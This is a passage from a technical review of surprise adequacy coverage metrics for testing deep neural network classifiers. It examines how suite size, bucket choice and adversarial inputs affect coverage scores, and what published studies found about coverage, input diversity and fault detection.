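Expected coverage rises from 35% to 92% across the three suites, although their inputs come from the same source. The ceiling can't correct for this because it is 100% for all three.

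A large suite from a narrow source can also score about as high as a small suite from a broader one. If another source spread its scores evenly over the ten buckets, ten inputs from it would cover 65% of them on average, about the same as 100 inputs from the source in the table.

Each new input is less likely to raise the score than the one before. The 11th input from the skewed source has about an 11% chance of filling an empty bucket, the 101st about 1.2%, and the 1,001st less than 0.1%. A score that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that the suite has filled every bucket it could. After 1,000 inputs, an average of 0.8 buckets would still be empty, but there would be a more than 90% chance that the next 100 inputs filled none.

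Real surprise scores bunch together too. The 10,000 MNIST test images that Kim and colleagues scored in 2018 filled 460 of 1,000 buckets under DSA and 295 under LSA. If each score were equally likely to fall in any bucket, only about 616 and 350 inputs would be needed to fill as many on average.

The formula assumes independent inputs, which a tester may not have. Consecutive frames from a car's camera look alike and probably get similar scores, so 1,000 frames from one drive may fill far fewer buckets than 1,000 frames from separate drives.

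Chen and colleagues showed the effect of size for KMNC, the neuron criterion that divides each neuron's range into sections. On a ResNet-20 classifier, 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples made with the C&W attack raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%. A tester who had tried only the adversarial examples might have attributed the whole increase to how unusual those inputs were. The growing suites of 2018 have the same problem.

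### What research on code coverage found about size

Researchers who study ordinary software have argued over suite size for years. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one above) reviews two 2014 studies that seemed to contradict each other. Both examined whether code coverage predicts how many mutants (copies of a program with a deliberately inserted fault) a suite detects.

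Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five Java projects. Coverage correlated moderately to strongly with the number of mutants detected, but the correlation was negligible to moderate among suites of the same size. Gopinath's team compared the existing suites of 250 projects and found that size didn't improve a prediction that already used coverage. Gopinath and Holmes both co-wrote the 2020 paper, which attributes much of the dispute to the use of random suites.

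When a researcher draws suites at random from a fixed pool, the paper explains, size "completely determines" how both coverage and fault detection are distributed. The chance of meeting any one test goal follows from counting. If K of the N tests in the pool meet the goal, a random suite of m tests contains at least one of them with probability:

P = 1 − C(N − K, m) / C(N, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For surprise coverage, the goal is a bucket, and K is the number of pool inputs whose scores fall into it. With 10 such inputs in a pool of 10,000, a random suite of 1,000 fills the bucket about 65% of the time. The earlier formula gives 63% because it allows the same input to be drawn more than once. A tester who has scored the whole pool can calculate the expected coverage of a random suite of any size by averaging P over all the buckets, without drawing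 any suites.

To control for suite size, several studies of neural networks compare only suites of equal size, with mixed results for surprise coverage. Chen and colleagues found that its link with errors varied between networks, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found no coverage measure with a consistent link to faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues warn that correlations at a fixed size can mislead. For instance, if nearly every random suite of a given size detects a fault, detection barely varies between suites, so its correlation with coverage will be low even for a good criterion.

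Some researchers prefer to build a suite by following the criterion, then compare it with random suites of the same size. To build the suite, a program picks tests at random and keeps each one that covers something new. On 231 real faults in Java programs, suites built this way from code coverage were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size, so the benefit of code coverage did not come only from adding more tests. The same method would suit surprise coverage, with the program keeping each input that fills an empty bucket.

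Size is better defined for an image classifier's test suite than for a Java program's. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues point out that developers can merge many tests into one, or split one into many, without changing what runs or how much work it takes. An image is a single input, and labelling 1,000 images costs roughly ten times as much as labelling 100. However, it is easier to build a large suite with low surprise coverage than one with low code coverage. The same paper cites Namin and Andrews's finding that large suites with low code coverage are unattainable in practice, but anyone can make a large suite with low surprise coverage by copying an image 10,000 times, since the copies all fall into one bucket.

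### Equal credit for common and rare scores

Buckets of equal width on the surprise scale don't hold equal numbers of inputs. In the ten-bucket example, the two most crowded buckets receive 80% of the inputs and account for 20% of the maximum score, while the five least crowded receive 2% of the inputs and account for half of the maximum score.

In a suite of 1,000 inputs, a tester could delete all but one of the roughly 500 in the most crowded bucket without changing the coverage, but deleting the only outlier in the rarest bucket would lower coverage by ten percentage points.

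Kim and colleagues wanted suites to reach less familiar inputs, so some extra credit for outliers is deliberate. A rare road scene may well deserve more attention than another clear view of a motorway. But a camera fault that smears the image could fall in the same bucket and add the same ten points, because an input's relevance doesn't affect the credit once its surprise score is below the upper bound.

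The low credit for crowded buckets matters because networks make errors on familiar inputs too. Suppose a suite of 1,000 inputs has about 500 in the most crowded bucket and one in the rarest. If the network gets 5% of the first bucket and all of the second wrong, the suite will contain about 25 errors from the crowded bucket and one from the rarest. If the suite resembles real use, most of the failures that users meet will come from the crowded bucket, which needs only one test for full credit. The rare failure could still be more dangerous, but a surprise score doesn't measure how dangerous a failure is.

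One input is also too few to estimate how well a network handles a given level of surprise. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) warns that a single test can't reflect a model's overall correctness, and calls for suites large enough to give statistically significant results. Surprise coverage is the same whether a bucket contains one input or 100, but if the network errs on 3% of the inputs in that bucket, one input has a 3% chance of revealing the problem, while 100 inputs have a 95% chance.

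The coverage formula doesn't use the correct labels, so a suite gets the same score whether the network classifies every input correctly or none of them. Code coverage has the same limitation, since a statement counts as covered even when the test that ran it fails.

A tester could reduce the credit for outliers by making each bucket hold the same share of a reference set's scores. With ten such buckets, the crowded low range would be divided into narrow buckets, while the most surprising tenth of inputs would share a single one. The score would then miss most of the distinctions between surprising inputs, which the measure was meant to capture. It would also approach its maximum quickly, since a random suite of 100 inputs resembling the reference set would be expected to cover more than 99.9% of the buckets.

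### Generating inputs to raise coverage

In coverage-guided testing, which Guo and colleagues survey, a program keeps altered inputs that raise the score, as in the NLC experiment. When the score is surprise coverage, making the inputs stranger is a good way to raise it.

Suppose a test suite starts with 100 ordinary inputs from the source in the table, and they fill six of the ten buckets. The four empty buckets will mostly be at the rare end. Adding four altered inputs, one for each empty bucket, would raise coverage to 100%, while adding 900 more ordinary inputs would raise expected coverage only to 92%.

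All four altered inputs could come from the same image. If adding noise to a picture of a 3 steadily raises its surprise score, the program can save a copy each time the score enters an empty bucket. The resulting suite has full coverage, but its surprising half is largely one digit with different amounts of noise.

The program would also throw away useful tests. An altered image that exposes a new kind of error adds no coverage if its score falls into a bucket that is already covered, so a program that selects only for coverage would discard it. Once every bucket is covered, the program would discard every new image.

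How easily a generator can raise the score in this way depends on how it alters images. Chen and colleagues point out that three of their attacks (C&W, BIM and JSMA) try to keep the altered image close to the original, whereas FGSM does not. FGSM is therefore more likely to produce images far from the natural ones, including some that are irrelevant to the task. They use this to explain why NBC and SNAC, which reward neuron values outside the training range, were more strongly linked to adversarial inputs under FGSM than under the other attacks. Surprise coverage also gives a generator an incentive to produce distorted images, as long as their surprise is below the upper bound.

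Repeating one strong attack may not be enough for high coverage, however, because the scores can bunch together, as they did on VGG-16. A generator would do better to vary the attack's strength, which spreads the scores out but doesn't make the images more realistic. Testers would still need to check that the images belong to the task, and to keep those that reveal errors whether or not they add coverage.

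### What to report with a coverage figure

A suite with 64% surprise coverage could contain 100 inputs from a skewed source or ten from an even one. To interpret the score, a reader needs at least the following details.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs | It sets the ceiling and strongly affects the expected score |
| Surprise formula, upper bound U and any lower bound | They decide which inputs count |
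| Number of buckets n | With the bounds, it fixes the width of each bucket |
| Layer or neurons used | Different layers give the same input different scores |
| Model version and training data | Retraining can move inputs to other buckets |
| Coverage of random suites of the same size | It shows how much of the score comes from size alone |

The random suites should come from a named pool, because a pool of daytime images sets an easier standard than one that includes night scenes. The spread of their coverage matters as well as the average. For 100 inputs from the skewed source, coverage averages 64% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A suite that covers 70% is therefore unremarkable, but at 90% the scores are clearly spread more widely than they would be by chance.

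Publishing the number of inputs in each bucket and the number above the upper bound would restore much of the information lost in the single score. If the inputs have labels, the number of errors per bucket is even more useful. In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues reported the suite sizes and each network's layer, bucket count and upper bound, but included no random suites of equal size for comparison.

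### Mentions in standards and testing guidance

The contents list of *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards organisation ETSI, includes "Surprise Adequacy" under test coverage criteria. Its subheadings are the basic idea and two scores for single inputs, LSA and DSA. There is no subheading for surprise coverage.

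The 2020 guidelines on testing AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, technical report 29119-11, have headings for six neural network coverage measures: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage (ISO/IEC, 2020). None of these headings is for surprise coverage. The newer specification 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems, has a clause headed "Specialist test coverage measures", but the contents list names no individual measure under it (ISO/IEC, 2025).

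The ISTQB syllabus is training material, not a standard. Its section on neural networks lists NC, KMNC and NBC as typical coverage measures and doesn't mention surprise coverage. ISTQB says such measures can reveal untested areas of a model, but structural coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will cope with real-world variation. It advises testers to use other techniques too, such as adversarial testing.

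## Whether higher surprise coverage means more varied inputs

The inputs in a test suite can vary in their distance from the training data, or they can differ from one another. Surprise coverage measures only the first kind of variety. The two kinds are easy to confuse because the 2018 argument for surprise coverage relied on the value of varied tests, and Guo and colleagues still describe surprise scores as a way to quantify a suite's diversity.

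### Ten objects in one bucket

Suppose a tester uses DSA with an upper bound of 2 and ten buckets. One suite has photographs of ten different objects, and each photograph scores 0.5. They all fall in the bucket from 0.4 to 0.6, so the suite's coverage is 10%. Another suite has ten copies of one photograph of a cat, each with more noise than the last, and the copies score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. That suite fills every bucket, so its coverage is 100%.

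Narrower buckets wouldn't separate the inputs in the suite of ten objects, since their scores are identical. The score leaves out direction, so even traces on opposite sides of the training data can share a bucket. In the earlier MDSA example, traces 2 units above and 2 units below the centre on the first neuron both score 1.

Different scores do guarantee some difference between inputs. MDSA is a distance from a fixed centre, so it obeys the triangle inequality:

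|MDSA(x) − MDSA(y)| ≤ D(x, y)

Here D(x, y) is the Mahalanobis distance between the two traces. Traces that score 1 and 4 must be at least 3 units apart, but two traces that both score 4 can be anywhere from 0 to 8 units apart, and the coverage figure is the same either way. A suite that fills many buckets must contain different inputs, but its traces could all lie on one straight line from the centre.

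High coverage could still be a useful sign of variety if, in real data, inputs that differ from one another also tend to lie at different distances from the training data. *FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of programs that generate tests by altering inputs, reports that diverse transformations raise coverage across different criteria. Its criteria include LSC, DSC and MDSC. However, a mixture of transformations may just move images to a wider range of distances from the training data, so this finding doesn't show whether coverage rises because the images differ more from one another.

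### Real test sets and altered copies

Yuan and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing real test sets with sets made from only 100 items, such as the noisy CIFAR-10 suites described earlier. The noise was weak enough to leave the pictures recognisable. For IMDb, they shuffled the words of 100 selected film reviews. For each dataset, they made one altered set the size of the real test set and another ten times as large.

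They expected a good measure of diversity to rank the real set highest, then the larger altered set, then the smaller one. The table shows how many buckets each set filled on IMDb.

| Measure and bucket width | Real reviews | Altered, ten times the size | Altered, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSC, 1 | 306 | 314 | 214 |
| LSC, 10 | 40 | 60 | 27 |
| LSC, 100 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| DSC, 0.01 | 176 | 185 | 153 |
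| DSC, 0.1 | 25 | 24 | 18 |
| DSC, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MDSC, 1 | 101 | 229 | 97 |
| MDSC, 10 | 18 | 43 | 22 |
| MDSC, 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Only DSC with a width of 0.1 gave the expected order. Its lead of 25 buckets to 24 is within the variation between repeated runs, so even this match could be due to chance.

None of the 36 image comparisons gave the expected order. They covered three networks (ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNet) with three bucket widths each, using all three measures on CIFAR-10 and only LSC on ImageNet. NLC, the measure Yuan and colleagues proposed, gave the expected order in every case.

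The larger altered set, helped by its size, beat the real set in 40 of the 45 text and image comparisons. Comparing sets of equal size is fairer:

| Data | Comparisons | Real set filled more buckets | Tie | Altered set filled more buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| ImageNet, LSC only | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The result is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the altered images filled more buckets than the real images in all 27 comparisons. With DSC and a width of 0.1, for instance, the real images filled 253 buckets on VGG16 and the altered images filled 565. The comparisons are far from independent, because they use the same data and only three networks. Yuan and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage responds to dissimilarity from the training data rather than to diversity. The results on IMDb and ImageNet are too mixed to show that altered copies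 generally score higher.

Yuan and colleagues counted only the buckets that the training data had left empty, which favoured the altered sets. Their reason was that training had already tested the network on the rest. The original measure also counts these familiar buckets. Suppose a real set fills 90 familiar buckets and 10 new ones, while an altered set fills 40 familiar and 30 new. The real set would score higher on the original measure, 100 to 70, but the altered set would score higher on this version, 30 to 10. The experiment therefore can't show how the sets would have ranked under the original measure.

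Yuan and colleagues also tested BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. They compared two suites of 16,000 inputs each, one covering all the classes and the other only half of them. Across 18 combinations of data, measure and bucket width, the suite with all the classes filled more buckets in 11, fewer in 6 and the same number in one. The differences were often tiny, such as 154 buckets against 153 for LSC on ImageNet. Because a generator like BigGAN draws its inputs at random and has no fixed set of training inputs, the researchers had to substitute a suite of 32,000 generated inputs. They described the coverage values as random, which makes this weaker evidence than the classifier results.

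### Whether altered copies look varied to the network

In their 2026 reply, Kim and colleagues dispute the expected order itself. They define diversity as how far the tests in a set can be told apart, and note that this depends on who or what is comparing them. A tester could compare two images by their pixels, their positions in a space that reflects meaning, or the neuron outputs they produce. Images that look almost the same to a person can produce very different neuron outputs, as adversarial examples often do. A set of noisy copies might therefore be varied when compared by neuron outputs.

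To support this, they compared histograms of neuron activation values on CIFAR-10, using 20 retrained copies of a network. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full test set's histogram and that of each smaller or altered set. The divergence is 0 when two histograms are identical. To find 100 representative images, they grouped the test images into 100 clusters and took the image nearest the centre of each.

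| Set compared with the full test set | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 100 representative images, unaltered | 0.0000218 |
| Altered copies of those 100 images | 0.0000795 |
| Altered copies of 100 random images | 0.0000587 |
| Altered copies of 100 images from one cluster | 0.0114 |

The copies made from one cluster diverged more than 140 times as much as those made from the representative images. Random choice, which Yuan and colleagues used, also gave a histogram close to that of the full set. Kim and colleagues concluded that altered sets don't have to be less diverse than the original.

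But the comparison measures how well a set represents the full test set, not how much its members differ. If a tester repeated each of the 100 representative images 100 times without noise, the share of activations at each value would stay the same, so the resulting 10,000 images would have the same divergence as the original 100. In the table, adding noise to the representative images moved them further from the full set. The result shows that 100 well-chosen images can represent 10,000, but it doesn't show that noisy copies add variety.

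Kim and colleagues also used a clustering method that projects the images into a space with fewer dimensions, groups them and counts how many groups a suite reaches. It divided the CIFAR-10 test set into 40 clusters. A single image fully covers a cluster, much as a single input covers a bucket in surprise coverage, so 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough to represent the whole set. This casts doubt on the expected order of the suites. If the clusters were equally large, 100 random images would reach about 37 of the 40 on average, so copies of those images could score nearly as well as the full test set.

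The objection weakens Yuan and colleagues' test, because a measure can rank the test sets differently and still reflect some reasonable notion of diversity. But it doesn't show that surprise coverage measures diversity. If altered copies of random images are about as diverse as the real set, a measure of diversity should give the two sets similar scores. On MobileNet, DSC with a bucket width of 0.01 counted 1,742 covered buckets for the altered set and 471 for the real set. The reply includes no experiment testing whether surprise coverage follows diversity from the network's viewpoint.

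Yuan and colleagues also measured cluster-based coverage, an older measure that compares neuron outputs within a layer and starts a new cluster when an output lies farther than a chosen distance from the existing clusters. When the sets were the same size, the real images formed more new clusters than the altered ones in 16 of 18 comparisons. The difference was usually small on CIFAR-10, such as 55 to 44 on ResNet50, but often large on ImageNet. These counts depend on the chosen distance, so they don't show which set is more diverse, but they suggest that the altered images' higher surprise coverage on CIFAR-10 didn't come from greater differences among their traces.

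Kim and colleagues distinguish coverage from diversity, so a defender could argue that surprise coverage's failure to track diversity doesn't count against it. But then the evidence the 2018 paper cited in favor of diverse tests would no longer directly support surprise coverage.

### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues measured differences among inputs directly in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. Their preferred measure, geometric diversity, doesn't use the network under test. It passes each image through VGG-16, a classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs, and takes the outputs of a late layer as the image's features. It then rescales each feature to between 0 and 1.

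If V is a table with one row of features per image, the geometric diversity of a set S is:

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume that the feature lists span when treated as arrows from a common starting point. Suppose two images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The arrows are at right angles and span a square of area 1, so G is 1. If the features are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the arrows almost overlap and span an area of 0.1, so G is 0.01. Two identical images have the same arrow, so the area and G are both 0.

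Ten noisy copies of one cat photo would therefore tend to score low if VGG-16 extracted similar features from them, while photos of ten different objects would usually score much higher. The score does not depend on how far the inputs are from the training data.

But geometric diversity can't simply replace surprise coverage. If the existing features stay fixed, adding an image multiplies G by h², where h is the distance from the new image's features to the space spanned by the others. The score falls whenever h is less than 1, and an exact duplicate reduces it to 0, which is why the researchers removed duplicates. A set also can't have more images than features. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing sets of equal size but not for tracking a growing suite.

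Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked geometric diversity by changing the number of classes in sets of 100 images. They started with 20 sets that each contained a single class, such as deer. They then replaced half of each set with images of another class, such as trucks, and kept adding classes until each set contained equal shares of all ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step.

Two other measures did less well. One, based on the standard deviation of each feature, generally rose too, but it dipped at seven classes on MNIST and between nine and ten classes on CIFAR-10. A set with two tight groups far apart can have a high standard deviation even though it contains only two kinds of image.

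The other measure was the compression distance that Feldt and colleagues had used to pick varied tests for ordinary software. Its average stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 and did not consistently rise with the number of classes. Scoring one set of 100 images also took about an hour. The researchers suspected that the image features and the compression program were a poor match. A measure of variety that works for ordinary programs may therefore need changes before it works for images.

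The class test is a sensible check because it changes the content of a set without changing its size. It is less informative about variety within a class, such as deer in different poses or weather. Geometric diversity also depends on VGG-16's features, which were learned from photographs and may miss differences that matter in handwritten digits. Kim and colleagues' argument implies that geometric diversity is one viewpoint among several.

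### Comparing geometric diversity with LSC and DSC

The researchers drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 unaltered images and calculated the Spearman correlation between geometric diversity and each coverage measure. They used five set sizes for each of six combinations of dataset and network, which gave 30 correlations each for LSC and DSC. They did not run the class test on surprise coverage.

| Measure | Average correlation | Range | Positive | Statistically significant |
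|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC | 0.09 | −0.26 to 0.46 | 20 of 30 | 1 (0.46) |
| DSC | −0.05 | −0.35 to 0.25 | 11 of 30 | 1 (−0.35) |

Even if the measures were unrelated, we would expect one or two of 30 correlations to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The single significant DSC result is also in the wrong direction, with more diverse sets tending to have lower coverage.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that diversity and coverage are generally unrelated in neural networks. The small average correlations support this for surprise coverage, but the individual correlations are less informative than they seem. The paper describes 60 sets of each size, but its p-values fit smaller samples. For example, it reports a correlation of 0.39 with a p-value of 0.11, which matches a sample of about 18 sets. With 60 sets, the p-value would be about 0.002. A sample of 18 would usually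 miss a moderate correlation, because only correlations above about 0.47 would be significant.

Small samples alone may not explain why surprise coverage did so poorly, because the same method detected a significant positive correlation between KMNC and geometric diversity in six of KMNC's 30 cases. The highest correlation was 0.66.

Random sets of the same size also tend to be similar. A set of 500 images drawn from ten equally common classes will nearly always contain all ten in roughly equal shares. If diversity hardly varies between sets, its correlation with surprise coverage is hard to detect. Comparing sets with one class to sets with ten would be a much stronger test.

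### An experiment that would settle the point

The class test could be repeated with surprise coverage. A tester would build suites of equal size from a large pool of unaltered images, with between one and ten classes in each suite, and choose the images without regard to their surprise scores. The upper bound and buckets would have to stay the same for every suite, and the buckets should be few enough that a suite could fill most of them. Different suites should start with different classes, since some classes may be more surprising than others.

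If LSC, DSC or MDSC rose steadily with the number of classes, that measure would reflect at least this kind of variety in practice. A flat result would count against the measure, but it's quite possible for DSA because deer inputs alone may range from very typical to very odd.

A tester usually needs to infer in the opposite direction, from high coverage to a varied suite. To test that inference, the researchers would build pairs of suites with the same size, class mix and average surprise but different coverage. One suite might have DSA scores close to 1, and the other scores spread evenly from 0 to 2. They would then compare the suites by geometric diversity and by the average distance between their activation traces. Using both measures would answer the objection that diversity depends on how it is measured.

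Another set of suites would include generated tests. The researchers would start with 500 different images and replace more and more of them with noisy copies of the rest, until only ten originals remained. They would count every filled bucket, including the familiar ones that Yuan and colleagues left out. If coverage rose while both diversity measures fell, a tester could not rely on coverage to show that a program was generating varied inputs.

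The researchers would need to repeat all of this with several bucket widths and retrained networks, because both can change coverage. If suites of unaltered images with higher coverage were consistently more varied, testers could use coverage as an indirect sign of variety for that kind of data. Otherwise, they would have to measure the differences among their inputs separately.

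## Whether higher surprise coverage means more faults found

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code and a failure is the wrong output it causes. A programmer can usually trace a failure to a faulty statement, but a neural network's wrong prediction isn't caused by one. Researchers who ask whether higher surprise coverage means more faults found must therefore first decide what to count as a fault.

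### Four meanings of "fault"

| What researchers count | How they count it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | The share of the suite that an attack method has altered | Some altered inputs don't fool the network |
| Wrong predictions | The share of inputs, natural or altered, that the network gets wrong | A hundred near-identical errors count a hundred times |
| Groups of similar errors | The number of groups that contain at least one error from the suite | The count depends on how a program forms the groups |
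| Mutants noticed | The number of deliberately faulty copies of the network that the suite exposes | The planted faults may not resemble real ones |

These counts can rank test suites differently. Suppose a suite of 100 images contains 40 adversarial examples. The network gets 30 of them wrong, along with 5 of the natural images, and the 35 errors fall into six groups. A second suite of 100 images produces 20 errors in 12 groups, so it finds fewer wrong predictions but twice as many kinds of error. The tester can't infer from either count how many mutants the suites would expose.

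### Suites with different shares of altered inputs

In the 2018 experiments, the suites grew as altered inputs were added, so the effect of the altered inputs could not be separated from the effect of suite size. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only suites of equal size. They used nine pairs of dataset and network: six image classifiers, two steering models and a network that recognises single spoken words.

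For each pair and attack method, they used 500 test suites at each of three sizes, each a random mix of natural and altered inputs. The experiments ran for more than six months on four parallel processes.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of altered inputs, for suites of 1,000 inputs. Each range spans the results for the different attack methods. Chen and colleagues call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7 and strong above 0.7.

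| Data and network | Accuracy on natural inputs | LSC | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.68% | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 96.07% | −0.01 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.45% | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.40 to −0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 71.42% | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.74 to −0.69 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 64.73% | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.20 to −0.01 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.27% | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.01 |
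| Road images, Dave | – | 0.96 to 0.99 | – |
| Road images, Chauffeur | – | 0.71 to 0.99 | – |
| Spoken words, DeepSpeech | 94.53% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

LSC had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine networks, and DSC did for two of the seven it applies to. The paper's abstract describes both measures together as successful on "more than half of subjects", but this is true only of LSC. The results for suites of 100 and 500 were similar.

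LSC still did much better than the neuron coverage criteria. Its correlation was 0.4 or more in 13 of the 29 combinations of network and attack, against five for SNAC and one for KMNC. The measures sometimes ranked the same suites in opposite orders. When Chen and colleagues blocked out parts of the road images for Chauffeur, the correlation was 0.99 for LSC and −0.99 for KMNC, so a tester using KMNC would have rated the suites with the most altered images as the least thorough.

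This is the strongest evidence that surprise coverage tracks what a tester would call faults, because suite size can't explain it. But the result depends on the upper bound. Most of the correlations fell sharply when Chen and colleagues lowered that bound for four of the classifiers.

The experiment also can't show whether coverage responds to errors or only to alteration, because mixed suites with more altered inputs nearly always had more errors. If an altered input typically fills more new buckets than a natural one, coverage will rise with the share of altered inputs, whether or not the network gets them wrong. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the share of wrong predictions and reached the same conclusions, which they expected because the two shares were strongly correlated.

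### Why the link breaks down on some networks

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results, one of which is that high adversarial scores fall into very few buckets, as on VGG-16.

Suppose DSA scores from 0 to an upper bound of 2 are divided into 1,000 buckets, each 0.002 wide. A suite of 1,000 natural images with scores scattered below 1.5 fills 300 buckets. The tester replaces half of the images with adversarial examples that all score between 1.50 and 1.52. The new images fill at most 11 buckets, and the 500 remaining natural images fill perhaps 220. Coverage drops from 30% to about 23%, even though the raw scores separate the two kinds of image perfectly.

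On other networks, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial and natural inputs had similar scores, so neither the scores nor the buckets could be used to separate them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low accuracy of networks trained on harder datasets. LSA and DSA both depend on the predicted class, and a network with 68% accuracy predicts the wrong class for about a third of natural images. Those images may get high surprise scores because they are compared with the wrong class, which would narrow the gap between natural and adversarial scores. Chen and colleagues suggest developing a score that doesn't depend on the predicted class. They did not test MDSC.

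Chen and colleagues apply this explanation to both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it doesn't fit DSC's correlation of −0.74 on CIFAR-100. If natural and adversarial inputs had the same spread of scores, replacing one kind with the other wouldn't change expected coverage, and the correlation would be close to zero. A strongly negative correlation means the adversarial inputs filled fewer buckets than the natural inputs they replaced. Bunched scores, as in the example above, would produce that result.

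If the scores are bunched, a tester could still benefit from ranking inputs by score or using narrower buckets at the top of the range. If the scores don't separate the inputs at all, no choice of buckets will separate them.

### Suites of natural inputs only

Chen and colleagues also measured how coverage correlates with the share of wrong predictions on natural inputs, which no attack has altered. They drew 500 suites of these inputs for each network and suite size.

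| Data and network | LSC | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Road images, Dave | 0.07 | – |
| Road images, Chauffeur | 0.01 | – |
| Spoken words, DeepSpeech | 0.07 | 0.11 |

No measure in the study, including the neuron coverage criteria, reached a moderate correlation on any network. LSC's correlation dropped from above 0.9 to 0.12 on MNIST and from at least 0.96 to 0.07 on Dave.

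DSC did slightly better than LSC here, whereas LSC had done better in the mixed suites. With 500 suites, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant, and DSC exceeded that on four of seven networks. Its best result was on ResNet-20, where its correlation with the share of altered inputs had been negative for every attack. A correlation measured with adversarial examples can therefore have the opposite sign from the correlation with natural errors on the same network.

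Chen and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the small number of natural errors, which leaves every suite with nearly the same error share. This explanation fits MNIST, where a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take four. Even if each extra error filled a separate bucket, four more errors would raise coverage by only 0.4 percentage points. But errors aren't scarce on ImageNet, where VGG-19 gets about 353 of every 1,000 images wrong.

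Suites drawn at random have similar error shares even when errors are common. For VGG-19, the share typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points between suites of 1,000 inputs, whereas the share of altered inputs in the mixed suites ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a network gets 10% of natural images and all adversarial images wrong. Suppose also that, in both kinds of suite, coverage rises by 0.1 percentage points for each extra percentage point of errors, and random sampling shifts it by about 1 point either way. In the mixed suites, the error share would range from 10% to 100%, and its correlation with coverage would be about 0.93. In random suites of 1,000 natural images, the error share would vary by only about 1 point, and the correlation would be about 0.09.

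The near-zero correlations are therefore compatible with a modest link between coverage and natural errors, or with no link at all. Either way, a tester would learn almost nothing about which of two random samples of ordinary data contains more errors by comparing their surprise coverage.

### Counting groups of similar errors

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every wrong prediction separately, even when several might have had the same cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* treats this as the central problem. It counts groups of errors instead, arguing that a suite which keeps exposing one weakness wastes the money spent on labelling.

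To form the groups, Aghababaeyan and colleagues collected every training and test image that a network got wrong. They described each image by its true and predicted classes and 512 features from VGG-16, a separate photograph classifier that they also used to measure geometric diversity. They then compressed these descriptions into fewer dimensions and looked for dense clusters separated by sparser regions. They counted each cluster as one fault and discarded the errors outside the clusters, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network.

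They then took the random suites of natural images from their diversity comparison, 60 of each size, and correlated each measure with the number of faults a suite reached. This again gave 30 correlations per measure.

| Measure | Positive and statistically significant, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| LSC | 3 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC | 2 each |
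| DSC | 0 |

LSC succeeded on three networks, each at only one of the five suite sizes. The researchers concluded that testers should not use coverage, as currently defined, to find as many faults as possible.

The results for LSC are slightly better than that count suggests. In the detailed figures for four of the six combinations, its correlation with faults was positive in 18 of 20 cases, though usually below 0.25. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a link as weak as the ones Chen and colleagues found for natural inputs. DSC's score of 0 out of 30 therefore doesn't contradict the four small but significant correlations they found for it.

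Aghababaeyan and colleagues also took the bounds and bucket counts for surprise coverage from earlier papers. A suitable LSA range depends on the network, so these settings may have put LSC at a disadvantage.

### How well the groups represent faults

The conclusion against surprise coverage depends on whether a cluster of errors can reasonably stand in for a fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this by retraining. They reasoned that if the images in a cluster share a cause, training on some of them should fix the errors on the rest, and should help less with errors from other clusters.

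They took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They repeated this five times with different random splits. The clusters contained only misclassified images, so the original networks' accuracy on them was 0%.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
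|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 64.6% | 27.7% |
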